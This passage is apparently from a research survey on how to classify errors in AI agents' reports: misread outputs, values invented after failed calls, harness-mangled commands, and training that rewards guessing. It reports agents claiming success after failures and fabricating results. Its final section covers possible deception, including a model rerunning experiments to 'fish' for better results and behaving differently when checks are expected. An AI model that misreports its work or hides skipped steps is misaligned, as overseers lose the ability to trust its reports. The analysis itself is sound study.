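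When the trace has no statement between the output and the report, the checker can establish that the number is misattributed, but not at which step it went wrong. In a long session, the harness may also have replaced the original outputs with a summary that already contained the swap. An agent that accurately copies a wrong summary has made no new mistake, so the checker should also compare the summary with the original outputs.

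Swapped digits are similarly hard to classify. If the output gives −7.4 for compound B and the agent's first note gives −4.7, nobody can tell whether the model misread the number or miswrote it. By convention, the procedure counts this as a misread output. The convention is useful because the agent may base everything it writes afterwards on the note.

### A value that appears nowhere

When a number is missing from the records, the agent may have invented it, changed a real value, or calculated it correctly without saving the calculation. Suppose the docking report gives −8.25 as the average score of A and B. No tool returned that number, but it is the correct mean of their scores, −9.1 and −7.4.

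The checker can start with the call that should have produced the value. If there was no call, the error is a never-run action. If the call failed, the error is a failed-call fabrication. If the call succeeded, the checker can repeat the calculation that the sentence implies, such as an average or a percentage change.

The checker should not try every possible formula, because some will match by chance. A hundred recorded values form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference and two ratios, which makes almost 20,000 candidates. A near match, such as a number with one different digit, is also weak evidence of a copying error, because in a large project almost any value resembles something in the files. If these steps don't show where the number came from, the checker should label it "untraced" and not "invented".

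### Errors wrongly blamed on the report

The first question is harder than it looks, because a trace usually contains the call as the model wrote it, which may not be what the program received. Several pieces of software parse the call and pass it on, and each can change it. For example, a model may write `console.log("test")` while the program receives `console.log(test)`, without the quotation marks.

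Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured such changes in 47,828 shell commands from real programming sessions on Windows. They focused on commands that the software might mangle, such as very long ones or those containing embedded code or backslashes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of these when it passed them to the Bash shell. Some changes merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without any reported error. On Linux, commands arrived intact when the harness passed them to the shell as a single argument, but four of the ten harnesses tested used other methods and changed some commands.

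In one experiment, 13 models each had to save a change to a code project three times, with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 runs ended with the agent claiming success.

If the output hid the change, the agent's report matched everything it could see, and the harness needs fixing. If the output showed an error and the agent still claimed success, the report is also at fault. The count of 19 does not separate these cases. A checker needs a record of what the program received to answer the first question properly.

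Without that record, people and models tend to blame the agent. Yang and colleagues gave a language-model judge the traces of 102 production failures. It blamed the model for 97 of them, although the path between model and program had caused 56. With two other prompts, the same judge blamed the path more often but did little better than chance. With one of these prompts, it correctly blamed the path for 29 of those 56 failures but wrongly blamed it for 20 of the other 46.

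These figures do not describe production failures in general, because the sample contained only failures with a visible error message and the researchers drew it separately from each verdict of their method. Their count of all 426 commands that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error is a better guide to frequency. The method attributed 306 (72%) to the path, 84 to the model, and the rest to another program that the command had started. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is an old model, and a stronger one might do better, but it would still lack the text that the program received.

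A wrong argument can mislead a checker in the same way. In Gurram's runs with a swapped argument, such as Manchester for London, errors rose by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points in runs where the altered call executed cleanly. The validator's labels show what went wrong in the 286 runs that changed from correct to incorrect:

| Label | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never repeated the call with the right argument | 157 |
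| The agent left out a required call | 48 |
| The agent refused the task | 39 |
| The agent fabricated a result | 27 |
| The answer contained wrong values | 9 |
| Every call was malformed | 6 |

Most of the 157 answers also contained values that the correct output did not support, but not all of these were reporting errors. The agent misread the output if it presented a temperature as London's when the output named Manchester, but it had no way to notice the swap if the output was only a temperature. Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the user's request, which would catch the swap before anyone examines the report.

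### Other ways to classify the errors

Researchers have proposed several other classifications. Lin and colleagues sort errors by the stage of an agent's work. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what the agent's action contradicts. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades an agent's goals, plans and actions separately. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups failures described in 27 papers into six clusters, one of which covers faults in the measurements themselves.

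| Classification | Categories |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reasoning, execution, perception, memory, communication |
| Zhang and colleagues | Contradicts the instructions, the earlier steps or the current observation |
| Jia and colleagues | Seven measures, including plan quality, tool selection, tool calling and logical consistency |
| Liu and colleagues | Planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction, tool use (14 subtypes) |
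| Albayaydh and colleagues | Tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination, security, measurement |

These schemes cover the whole of an agent's work, so they separate few types of error within the report. The "tool calling" measure of Jia and colleagues includes both wrong parameters and misread outputs, which need different repairs. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the docking agent's swapped digits and its wrong ranking would probably both count as contradicting an observation. Liu and colleagues have no subtype for a value invented after a failed call. They also count a run as hallucinated whenever its final answer is wrong, so a run that faithfully reported a mistaken docking score would count.

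Only Liu and colleagues directly measure how well people agree on the type. Before discussing their differences, annotators agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run contained a hallucination, in 81.9% on the category and in 77.9% on the responsible step. They were checking suggestions from language models, which may have increased their agreement.

Models did much worse at the task. The best of 13, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. For tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, not far above the 7.2% for guessing. The benchmark leaves out runs on which four judge models agreed, so it contains only the harder cases. On another collection of traces, Hou and colleagues report a best F1 of about 0.42 for naming all the categories of error present, again with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

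Other published agreement figures don't measure agreement on error type. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, judge models matched human labels on 76–77% of 160 samples, but those labels record whether an action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated, not the type of hallucination. Jia and colleagues' judges matched human scores 73.1% of the time on a three-level scale. Their efficiency judge gave almost the same score each time it graded the same run but matched the human score in only 35.6% of cases, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence that it is right.

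Jia and colleagues offer some support for asking separate questions. Six specialised judges together caught 95% of the known errors in one test set, while a single general judge caught at most 54.8%. But six judges also have more chances to flag something. The measures also overlap, since human annotators assigned the 281 errors to them 570 times, about two measures per error.

Nobody has measured how well people agree when they use the five questions above. The first two should be the easiest to agree on, because they concern what is in the record. People are more likely to disagree about whether an explanation follows from the results.

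### The argument for a single cause

All these classifications could be beside the point if training produces every type of error in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess on a hard exam. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose guess has a probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost k points, guessing would pay only when

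p > k / (1 + k)

If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and abstaining scored zero, a model would have to be more than 75% sure of its answer for answering to raise its expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that current training and evaluation reward guessing, and they propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

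A model has many opportunities to guess when it writes an agent's report. A complete report on three compounds would include a score for C and a reason for A's strong binding, and the docking agent supplied both without evidence. On this view, answering the five questions shows where information was missing, but the model filled each gap for the same reason.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best experimental support. The researchers gave the model requests that each needed one particular tool, such as a clock, but gave it no tools. Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases, and in 90.2% after training that rewarded it for reasoning and then using tools. The rate also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics problems without tools, so a change in training can increase an error unrelated to the training tasks.

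When Yin and colleagues trained the model on the same tool tasks without the reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that reasoning is the main factor, but the model that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, which may explain some of the difference. The effect was far smaller in a later model, Qwen3-32B, which invented tools in 5.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on.

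The experiment covered only missing and irrelevant tools, so it mostly concerns never-run actions. It did not test whether the trained model also misread more outputs or miscopied more numbers. The same training raised the model's score on a separate test of correct tool calls from 13.6% to 23.5%, so not all of its tool use got worse.

Even if hallucination underlies all four types of error, it may itself have several causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three explanations for it: scoring that rewards guesses, human raters who reward agreement, and a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Better rewards could address the first two, but not the third.

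### Whether different remedies move different errors

If one tendency produced all the errors, weakening it should make them all rarer. The most useful evidence therefore comes from testing the same change on several kinds of error. Kaynar and colleagues did this on a small scale with an instruction never to invent a value, which reduced fabrication after a denied permission but not after partial data.

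*MIRAGE-Bench* allows a broader comparison. Zhang and colleagues froze agents' sessions just before a point where a mistake was likely and had different models choose the next action. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better overall than its ordinary chat model, but not in every situation:

| Situation | Hallucinated actions, chat model | Hallucinated actions, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for information the agent does not have | 26.6% | 42.8% |
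| The user's goal is impossible | 60.0% | 34.8% |
| The instructions are ambiguous or misleading | 41.5% | 5.3% |
| Earlier steps contain errors | 33.8% | 7.0% |

The reasoning model invented more answers to questions it could not answer, which fits *The Reasoning Trap*, but it made fewer of the other errors. This combination is hard to explain with a single tendency that training strengthens or weakens. The comparison is limited, however, because some sessions were too long for the DeepSeek models, which left their results incomplete. The two models may also differ in ways other than reasoning, and the situations do not correspond to the five types of reporting error.

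Repairs to the software around the model have narrow effects. Yang and colleagues replayed failed tasks after correcting the path that commands took. The repair fixed 137 of the 173 tasks in which the software had changed a command and none of the 187 in which it had not. Similarly, native function calling makes a request more likely to lead to a call but has no obvious effect on how a model reads the result.

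This is weaker evidence against a shared cause than it seems, because such repairs remove an opportunity for error without changing the model's tendencies. A stop sequence can prevent a model from inventing a result, but its success doesn't show why the model would have invented one. The status line that reduced fabrication after failed calls may even support Kalai and colleagues' explanation, because it gives the model an approved way to report that it has no answer.

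A better test of whether the types share one cause would be to train a model to admit missing information and measure all five types before and after, on the same tasks. None of the studies discussed here did this. Anthropic's improvement on requests for missing tools covers only one type of error. Yin and colleagues also reduced invented tool use by training the model to prefer honest responses, but they measured only that error. Their training also made the model substantially less useful.

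The guessing account fits some types better than others. It explains why a model would supply a score for C, whose real score was missing. It explains B less well, because the correct score was in the context and the model gained nothing by writing another. The errors in Hoang's flight tables increased steeply with the number of rows, which looks more like a limit of ability than a preference for complete answers. Misleading tool output is a separate cause, which no change to the model's training will correct.

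### Intent as a separate question

The five questions don't cover whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. An agent might report a score for C because it lost track of which compounds it had docked, or because it was hiding a skipped step. In both cases the report is the same and the call is missing. It is therefore better to treat deception as a property that an error of any type may have than as a sixth type, because a deceptive error would also fit one of the other five.

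Some terms in this field imply more about intent than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues exclude "non-deceptive" failures from their benchmark, by which they mean failures that are easy to notice, such as a run that stops without an answer. They use "deceptive" only to mean that a failure looks plausible.

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants others to believe. The most direct evidence that an agent lied would be a true statement in its notes that its report contradicts or omits. Claude Fable 5's note that it was rerunning experiments to "fish" for better results comes close to such evidence, but Owen and Bye left the question of intent open.

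Whether o3 lied about running code on a laptop is also unresolved. Calling the claim a lie would require evidence, such as from the model's private reasoning, that it had represented the claim as false. Its implausible claim about a weekend of reading is a weaker candidate for a lie.

A missing note is weak evidence either way, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Another approach is to vary whether the agent has reason to expect a check. If the agent made far fewer false claims when told that the user would see the log of executed calls, that would suggest the claims depend on the chance of being caught. This would not be conclusive, because mentioning the log might also remind the agent to consult it.

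An agent that lost track of its work may need only a list of the calls that ran. But if an agent recorded a failure and then reported success, it already had information about the failure, so its other claims need checking too. A checker can record intent beside the error type as "contrary note found" or, for most errors, "unknown".
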